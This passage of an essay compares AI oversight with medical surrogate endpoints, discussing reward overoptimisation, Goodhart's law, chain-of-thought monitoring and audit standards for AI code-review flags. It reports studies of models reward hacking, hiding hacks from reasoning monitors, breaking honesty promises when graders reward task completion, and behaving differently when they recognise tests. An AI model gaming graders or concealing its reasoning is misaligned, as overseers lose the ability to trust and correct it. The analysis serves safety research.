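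In surrogate-endpoint terms, the score is the surrogate and each round of training is a new treatment. Suppose people have checked 1,000 of a model's answers and found that those with higher scores are usually better. They can't tell from this individual-level association whether training that raises the score also improves the answers, because training may produce answers unlike any of the 1,000.

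The general problem is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### A score that keeps rising

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens in language models. Developers commonly train a language model to produce answers that a reward model, itself trained on people's preferences, rates highly. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the OpenAI team treated a large reward model's ratings as the truth instead. The team used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

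The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The other method was *reinforcement learning*, which repeatedly adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model went on rising. For best-of-n, the true score followed a simple formula:

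true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n) measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The number α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's faults reduce that rate. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
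| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The curve is regular enough to predict. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. But they could find the peak only because they had the true scores. An overseer who had only the reward model's score would see steady improvement both before and after the peak.

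Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a better check delays the decline. The experiment may understate the problem because it treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition, while people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research varied the amount of preference data but did not identify an explicit law for its effect, so developers still can't easily calculate how much optimisation a given set of human judgements will support.

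### Measures that work only for the old behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer an explanation for the decline. They argue that designers usually imagine ordinary behaviour and choose a measure that correlates with success there. In a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys, so it looks like a reasonable target. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the drivers behind them stuck.

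A *policy* is a system's way of choosing actions, and the *base policy* is its policy before training on the measure. Laidlaw and colleagues call a measure a *correlated proxy* if it correlates with the true goal under the base policy. They define *reward hacking* as training on the proxy that leaves the true result worse than under the base policy. By this definition, the model in the table above would not yet count as reward hacking at 22,000 answers, although its true result has fallen from its peak.

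They tested five simulations. Higher numbers are better, and the units differ from row to row.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
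| Insulin doses (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | Comes from a small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards a spot where all the plants appear watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true goal under the base policy, so it would have passed the usual kind of validation study. Training on it made the true result worse.

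The last column shows the remedy, which is to penalise the system for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the result:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, r is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal, and χ² measures how far the system has moved from the base policy. For example, if r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations, the true gain is at least 0.6 when χ² is 6.25. When χ² is 16, the lower bound falls to −0.5, so the system may have become worse. The theorem doesn't apply if the trained system does things that the base policy never did.

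This resembles a context of use. An overseer can estimate r from ordinary behaviour, for which true outcomes may exist, and then rely on the proxy only for behaviour that stays close to the ordinary.

The remedy is harder to apply than the table suggests. The researchers used the true goal to find the best penalty strength, but an overseer often can't observe the true goal. It also matters what the penalty measures. In the insulin simulation, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than normal in each dose, yet the patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in both the doses and the patients' condition improved on the base policy, but penalising changes in the doses alone did not.

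Penalties can also have side effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that a common penalty for drifting led a model to hack its tasks while writing reasoning that suggested it was really solving them.

### Goodhart's law and failed surrogates

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which Gao and colleagues used to interpret their curve. Three of the variants fairly closely match ways that surrogate endpoints fail.

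| Variant | Example in AI training | Nearest medical case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional: high scores are partly luck | The best-scoring of 1,000 answers is probably one that the reward model overrated | The first bevacizumab trial, if its result was a "random high" |
| Extremal: the relationship fails outside the usual range | Longer answers are better up to a point, and training goes past it | Possibly high-dose Epogen |
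| Causal: something else produces both the score and the quality | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information | Raising CD4 counts late in pregnancy |
| Adversarial: the model manipulates the measure | A model finds out how its grader works and exploits it | None, since a drug can't detect a trial |

The regressional variant is the mildest. Suppose the reward model makes random errors and its scores have a reliability of 0.8, like the eval in Schultzberg's example. An answer that scores 5 points above average will then be about 4 points better than average. Selecting for higher scores still improves the answers, but by less than the scores rise. Gao and colleagues' true scores eventually fell, so random error can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant.

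*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme random errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the highest-scoring cases have worse results. A measure can then work well for most cases and still mislead an overseer about the top few, which are the ones a developer would select.

Side effects like torcetrapib's don't fit neatly into any of the four variants. The closest match in AI is a proxy that leaves out something important, as the proxy in the pandemic simulation did. Gao and colleagues treat such omissions as similar to the extremal variant, because a missing factor may hardly matter until optimisation starts to sacrifice it.

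### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may also have information that the people who check it lack. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting such a model to report that information *eliciting latent knowledge*.

Suppose a developer trains a model to read companies' records and output whether each company broke the law. Lawyers supply 10,000 verdicts for training, and 97% of them are right. In the other 300 cases, somebody disguised an illegal payment well enough to fool the lawyers, though the model can detect it. Training could produce a model that reports what the records show, or one that reports what a lawyer would conclude. The truthful model disagrees with the lawyers only on those 300 cases, where the training software marks it wrong. It scores 97% and the model that imitates lawyers scores 100%, so training favours the imitator.

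Better labels would help only partly. With the 300 bad verdicts removed, both models would score 100%, so training would not favour either. The models would still differ on new cases that fool lawyers, where a superhuman model would be most useful. More verdicts from lawyers with the same weakness would not distinguish the two models.

To separate them, an overseer needs cases where the truth is known another way and a human checker would get it wrong. For example, an accountant could hide an illegal payment in real records. A model that reports the payment when lawyers miss it is doing more than imitating lawyers. This evidence is still limited because invented payments may differ from real ones, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

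### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to learn how the model reached its conclusion. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in 2025, reports that a weaker model could detect a stronger model's hacking by reading its reasoning, and that this can work far better than examining actions and answers alone. The written reasoning is therefore a useful surrogate for the model's actual method. OpenAI also tried rewarding models for reasoning that passed the monitor, and found that light optimisation made the models more capable and better behaved.

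*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for hacks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Hacks are solutions that score well without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Open discussion of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

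If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. An overseer who counted mentions would conclude that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though silent hacking had roughly quadrupled. This is very close to the surrogate paradox.

Google compared the run with a similar one in which the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the first. Whether the penalty also increased hacking is less clear, since a model may learn to hack more during training anyway. The first run was small, and Google did not use it to build any product. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

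Like Google, Anthropic has done this by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these incidents give a misleading picture of how well current models behave. It adds that the damage is limited because Anthropic's own safety case doesn't rely much on reading the reasoning.

Written reasoning can be a poor check even when the model hasn't been trained against it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges grade models' analyses of security flaws as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The judges had the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and the right answer. For one model, their grades matched human experts' grades 42% of the time, while grading everything "correct" would have matched 53%.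 An overseer should therefore check that a monitor works before asking whether training has weakened it.

### Learning what the grader rewards

Training can also teach a model to look for whatever its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its outputs, is likely to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. Ordinary tests can't detect it, because whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend. Eliciting latent knowledge is hard for the same reason.

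Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed this. The team then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

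They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The last column shows how relying on behavioural tests can mislead. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. But a developer who tested both versions under a grader known to reward honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9%, and might have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

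The team first tested the method on models deliberately trained to please a known party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right party. But the o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. The experiments mainly covered coding, and the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others.

The pattern also appears outside OpenAI. *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight and its grader's ability.

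Models can also sometimes recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about feedback and oversight as training went on, and warns that such reasoning may not stay visible. Højmark and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the task nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

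Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse than it otherwise would, so it can bias the results in either direction. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini sometimes behaved worse, often because it treated the situation as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. An overseer therefore can't correct for test recognition by marking every score down.

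### Which of medicine's defences carry over?

Medicine has this problem too, because drug companies, unlike the drugs themselves, adapt to the check. A company that screens 1,000 compounds and develops the one with the best effect on a surrogate is using best-of-n. It may also favour the endpoint, patients and analysis that make its drug look good. Regulators have dealt for decades with companies that have a stake in the results, so some of their defences should be useful against a model that has adapted to its check.

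But the comparison understates the difficulty with AI. Companies choose among a limited number of compounds over several years, whereas training can make a huge number of small adjustments in weeks. A drug also works the same way inside a trial as outside it, while a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. People in a trial may behave differently too, which is why researchers try to hide who is getting the drug. The equivalent for AI would be a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, which gets harder to design as models get better at recognising tests.

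Keeping test data out of training is a defence that carries over from biomarkers to AI, and the Swedish ECG team's lockbox is a good example to follow. With AI, developers need to keep both the test cases and the scoring method out of training. A model trained to score well with a particular grader will probably score well with it on new questions too, even where the grader is wrong. Choosing the version with the highest test score would also inflate the result. If 20 versions are equally good and the test has a random error of 1 point, the best-scoring version will look about 1.9 points better than it is.

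**Fixed versions.** An overseer can insist on a fixed version of any model, as the EMA did for AIM-NASH, but this can't undo what the model has already learned. The late version of o3 was fixed while Højmark and colleagues tested it, and its behaviour still depended on what it had learned about its grader.

**Prespecified analysis** carries over best because it restricts the people who run the tests, and those who test AI models have much the same incentives as those who test drugs. Gao and colleagues' prediction for 60,000 answers is convincing because they chose the formula before they had the data. Li and colleagues fixed their final test cases in advance and propose that researchers state, for each claim about oversight, which steps in the argument they have tested and which they have only assumed. Even a good analysis plan doesn't help if the model has learned to exploit the measure.

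Developers can also keep replacing the check as the language model changes, by collecting new human judgements of its latest answers and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that each new reward model restarts the curve. With reinforcement learning, the true score after moving a distance d is d × (α − β × log d). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, moving a distance of 8 against one reward model gives a true score of −0.3, which is worse than no training. Covering the same distance in four steps of 2, with a new reward model for each, gives about 1.3 per step, or 5.2 in total.

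This is the closest equivalent to validating a surrogate again for each new class of drug. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the gains add up. People also have to be able to judge the new answers. Where they consistently make the same mistake, each new reward model will learn it.

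## What standard of evidence should a superhuman judgement meet?

There seems to be no official standard for relying on AI judgements that people cannot check. American bank regulators publish detailed guidance on banks' statistical models, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the 2026 revision excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. With some extrapolation, an overseer can still assemble a standard from the rules for biomarkers and the research on AI oversight.

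Suppose programmers and AI agents at a software company propose 100,000 code changes a year, and a person reviews each one before release. The company also has an AI model that flags some changes as unsafe, including many in which the reviewers see nothing wrong.

Real companies are close to this situation. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown and reviewers now make fewer comments per line. Cleaner code could be part of the reason, but the change is also consistent with reviewers being unable to keep up.

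The company could use the flags for *extra review*, where people still review every change and flagged changes also go to a security specialist. Or it could use them for *release without review*, where people review only the flagged changes and the rest go straight to users. The model's output is the same in both cases, but release without review needs far more evidence.

### Eight requirements

The last column of the table separates existing rules from extrapolation.

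| Requirement | In the code example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | A statement of which programs and kinds of fault the flag covers, and what happens when there is no flag | FDA rule for biomarkers |
| Fixed version | Retraining the model triggers new tests | EMA condition for AIM-NASH, applied more strictly |
| Repeatability | The same change gets the same result each time | FDA analytical validation |
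| Scoring against known answers | Past changes that caused incidents, and faults that specialists plant | FDA clinical validation; planting faults is an extrapolation |
| Shortcut tests | The flag disappears when someone repairs the fault, but not when someone changes the author's name | Research practice |
| Evidence from several settings | Different teams, programming languages and authors, and code that programmers revised after a flag | Extrapolation from surrogate statistics |
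| Random audits after deployment | Specialists examine a random sample of unflagged changes | Extrapolation from the trials required after accelerated approval |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A number of audit failures, set in advance, that ends the use | FDA power to withdraw approvals; the fixed number is an extrapolation |

A model that looks for dangerous code might use the author's experience as a shortcut. If new employees write more dangerous code, the model could score well by flagging their work, but it would then miss a dangerous change by a senior programmer.

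Revised code needs its own test because programmers will respond to the flags. An AI agent might keep editing a change until the flag disappears, which could remove the fault or only hide it from the model. Specialists should examine some changes after revision to see whether the danger went away with the flag. This is the trial-level question from the study of surrogate endpoints, and a high score on ordinary code doesn't answer it.

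### Tiers of use

The company can start using the flags before it meets every requirement. Friends of Cancer Research has proposed a similar arrangement for biomarkers, in which four tiers would replace the FDA's single decision at the end of the process. The last column of the table below applies those tiers to the code example.

| Proposed tier | Evidence for a biomarker | Equivalent use of the flag |
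|---|---|---|
| Tool validation | The test measures reliably | The company records flags but nobody acts on them |
| Exploratory recognition | Plausible biology and early clinical evidence | Researchers investigate some of the flags |
| Development qualification | Association with the outcome | A flag triggers extra review |
| Full qualification | Strong evidence, informed by consistency across studies or populations | A change with no flag goes out without review |

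Under the FDA's draft framework for AI, a dangerous release has the same consequence for both uses of the flag, but the model has much more influence when nobody else examines the code. Influence can therefore determine the tier, and consequence can determine how much evidence the company needs within that tier. A change to software that controls an insulin pump should need more evidence than a change to the colour of a button.

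Tiers might also reduce delays. Friends of Cancer Research reports that after the FDA accepts a letter of intent, developers take a median of 32 months to submit a qualification plan, or 47 months for a surrogate endpoint. But Congress would have to change the law to allow tiers, because the law defines qualification as one decision based on a complete set of evidence.

The proposal calls for caution, partly because ten of the 19 members of the working group behind it work for drug companies, which would benefit from earlier recognition. One of them, Michael Montalto, compared tiers to accelerated approval in Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*. The comparison is also a reason for caution, since some drugs stayed on the market for years before the FDA withdrew their accelerated approval. Recognition at an intermediate tier for AI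 should probably expire unless the developer supplies more evidence by a set date.

Regulators have raised other concerns about a related set of proposals in the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*. They said that decisions that companies see as inconsistent may reflect real differences in how each company wants to use a biomarker, and that the FDA may find some of the suggested tasks hard to carry out without more resources or help from others. The institute recommends that the evidence required depend on how much uncertainty a proposed use would create, not only on the type of biomarker. By that test, extra review needs less evidence because people still check every change.

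### Why most flags will be false

Suppose 1,000 of the company's 100,000 changes are dangerous and the reviewers catch 900 of them. They approve the other 99,100 changes, including 100 dangerous ones. The model flags 90% of dangerous changes and 2% of safe ones, both overall and among the changes that reviewers approved.

| Changes that reviewers approved | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,980 |
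| Not flagged | 10 | 97,020 |

Only 90 of the 2,070 flags are correct, or one in 23. Dangerous changes are so rare at this stage that even a low error rate of 2% on safe ones produces far more false flags than true ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the model classifies about 98% of these changes correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly.

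If a specialist needs an hour for each flag, the company spends 23 hours to find one dangerous change. That is worthwhile for a payment system but perhaps not for a game. The specialist must also be able to recognise the fault. After 22 false alarms, someone who rereads the code and again sees nothing wrong will probably dismiss the flag. The extra review should therefore use a different method, such as attacking a copy of the software to see whether the suspected fault can be exploited.

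The company also needs to test the reviewers and the model together, because reviewers may become careless once they know that a model is checking too. If the reviewers' catch rate fell from 90% to 75%, and a weaker model caught only half of the dangerous changes they missed, 125 would get through, compared with 100 before the company had the model. The company could detect this by randomly choosing which changes get the model's help and comparing how many dangerous ones reach the release stage in each group.

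### What release without review requires

When people stop reviewing unflagged changes, the model also has to catch the faults that reviewers used to catch. It still misses 10%, but now of all 1,000 dangerous changes, so 100 of the 97,120 changes it passes are dangerous. That is as many as the reviewers let through on their own, and ten times as many as would get through with extra review, assuming that specialists confirm every correct flag.

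The company can estimate this risk by auditing a random sample of unflagged changes. If a share p of them is dangerous, the chance that n audits find none is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

| Audits with no dangerous change | Upper bound on the rate | Dangerous releases a year at that rate |
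|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 970 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 97 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

Three hundred clean audits would prove almost nothing here, since only 1% of all changes were dangerous before anyone checked them. With 3,000 clean audits, the company could show that the model is about as safe as the reviewers it replaces. It would need 30,000 to show that release without review is as safe as extra review. That is nearly a third of the unflagged changes, and auditing them would use up much of the time the company hoped to save.

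The invented model would probably fail an audit of 3,000, because a sample that size would contain about three dangerous changes on average. If the auditors found one, the upper bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the company would need roughly 4,700 audits to support a bound of 0.1%. If the company then repaired the model, it would have to audit a new sample, because the repair might fix only the fault that the auditors had found.

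Testing a model with planted faults takes far fewer checks than random auditing. If specialists plant 300 dangerous faults and the model flags them all, its miss rate is probably below 1%. With an estimated 1,000 dangerous changes a year, a 1% miss rate would mean 10 dangerous releases a year, the same bound that 30,000 random audits would give. But this works only if the planted faults resemble the real ones and the estimate of 1,000 is about right. The company therefore also needs random audits to find the kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

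#### When the auditor has the same blind spot

All these figures assume that auditors recognise a dangerous change when they examine one. If they recognise only a share s of the faults that the model misses, the bound becomes

95% upper bound ≈ 3/(n × s)

With s at 10%, 3,000 clean audits support a rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. If s is zero, every audit will be clean, no matter how many the company runs.

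This problem is likely if developers trained the model partly on reviewers' verdicts, because it will have learned to pass what reviewers pass. It is also likely if the auditor is another AI model with similar training. The company can estimate s by giving auditors planted faults that the model missed, but auditors and model may both miss a kind of fault that nobody knows how to plant. The company can reduce the risk with other methods, such as attacking the running software or tracing later incidents to the changes that caused them, but it can't rule out a fault that every available method misses.

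#### When to stop

The company has to keep auditing after it adopts the model, because it no longer learns what people would have found in the changes they don't review. It also needs to decide in advance which results would make it stop using the model. Suppose it agrees to restore full review if auditors find at least two dangerous changes in any batch of 3,000. If the true rate of dangerous changes is 0.01%, a batch will trigger this rule by mistake about 4% of the time. If the rate has risen to 0.1%, a batch will trigger it about 80% of the time.

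Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar commitment for AI research. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to pause development and any release that depended on that work. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release and require it to roll back earlier releases. A company could borrow these penalties for code flags, but the test measures understanding, and people can understand a change well and still miss the fault in it.

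### Who should judge the evidence?

A company that tests its own model can choose the sample, the auditors and when to stop, so somebody else should check the results. Drug companies have to convince the FDA. AI companies have begun to invite outside evaluators, but they largely control the terms.

In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

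Those redactions can be extensive. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about this, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied by letter that the company could not share the missing material even with the committee, because it might help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

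Even so, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

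NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A critic told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

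Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

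These restrictions would matter in the code example. An evaluator would need to draw the audit sample, find out whether developers had trained the model on the reviewers' verdicts, and talk freely to reviewers, who would know if their colleagues had stopped reading the flags. The evaluator would also need access to model versions the company uses internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

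Giving an evaluator access doesn't make it independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but this doesn't address friendships or authority. METR can publish an awkward report, but it can't block a model's release the way the FDA can block a drug. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

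Evaluators could partly remedy this by publishing their evidence as well as their verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for companies to choose evaluators that are too friendly. Cotra also thinks that current safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence. For code flags, a company could publish much of this evidence without revealing any code, including how it drew the audit sample, how many changes specialists examined and how many faults they found.

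### Missing answers, slow reviews and lost benefits

Sometimes overseers will never learn whether a judgement was correct. A successful attack on a code change proves that the change is dangerous, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe. An overseer can therefore confirm some flags one by one but usually has to judge unflagged changes as a group. A model's warning that a design will cause serious trouble in 20 years can't yet be checked individually or as part of a group. It belongs in the exploratory tier, where people can use it to decide what to investigate but not to skip a check. This limits what the standard can approve, and people will fail to act on some correct warnings as a result.

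AI companies may release new models faster than anyone can finish testing them. Friends of Cancer Research suggests that biomarker developers agree in advance what evidence each expected change will need, as makers of medical devices can already do. A software company could likewise agree that a small update needs only automated tests, while a newly trained model also needs new audits.

The company could also reuse much of its evidence when it updates the model. Whether an old code change was dangerous doesn't depend on which model examined it, so the company can test each new version on changes that specialists have already audited. It must keep those changes out of training and regularly add new ones, because choosing the best of many versions on the same test would inflate the result. At two hours each, 3,000 new audits would take 6,000 hours, or about three and a half people working for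 a year. The company could hire more auditors to finish sooner, and keep using the old version in the meantime.

Strict rules can still prevent benefits. If an ordinary review takes half an hour, skipping 97,120 of them would save nearly 49,000 hours a year. Requiring a rate of 0.01% would also hold the model to a higher standard than the reviewers, who let through 0.1%. For ordinary code, the company could reasonably accept 0.1%.

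For a payment system, the company should probably require more evidence, partly because extra review is available and would let through only 10 dangerous changes a year instead of 100. An attacker who found a kind of fault that the model always misses could also exploit it repeatedly, whereas different human reviewers might catch it. But waiting for a reviewer can be dangerous when users need an urgent security fix. The context of use could let the company release such a fix immediately if the model doesn't flag it, and require a person to review it the next day.
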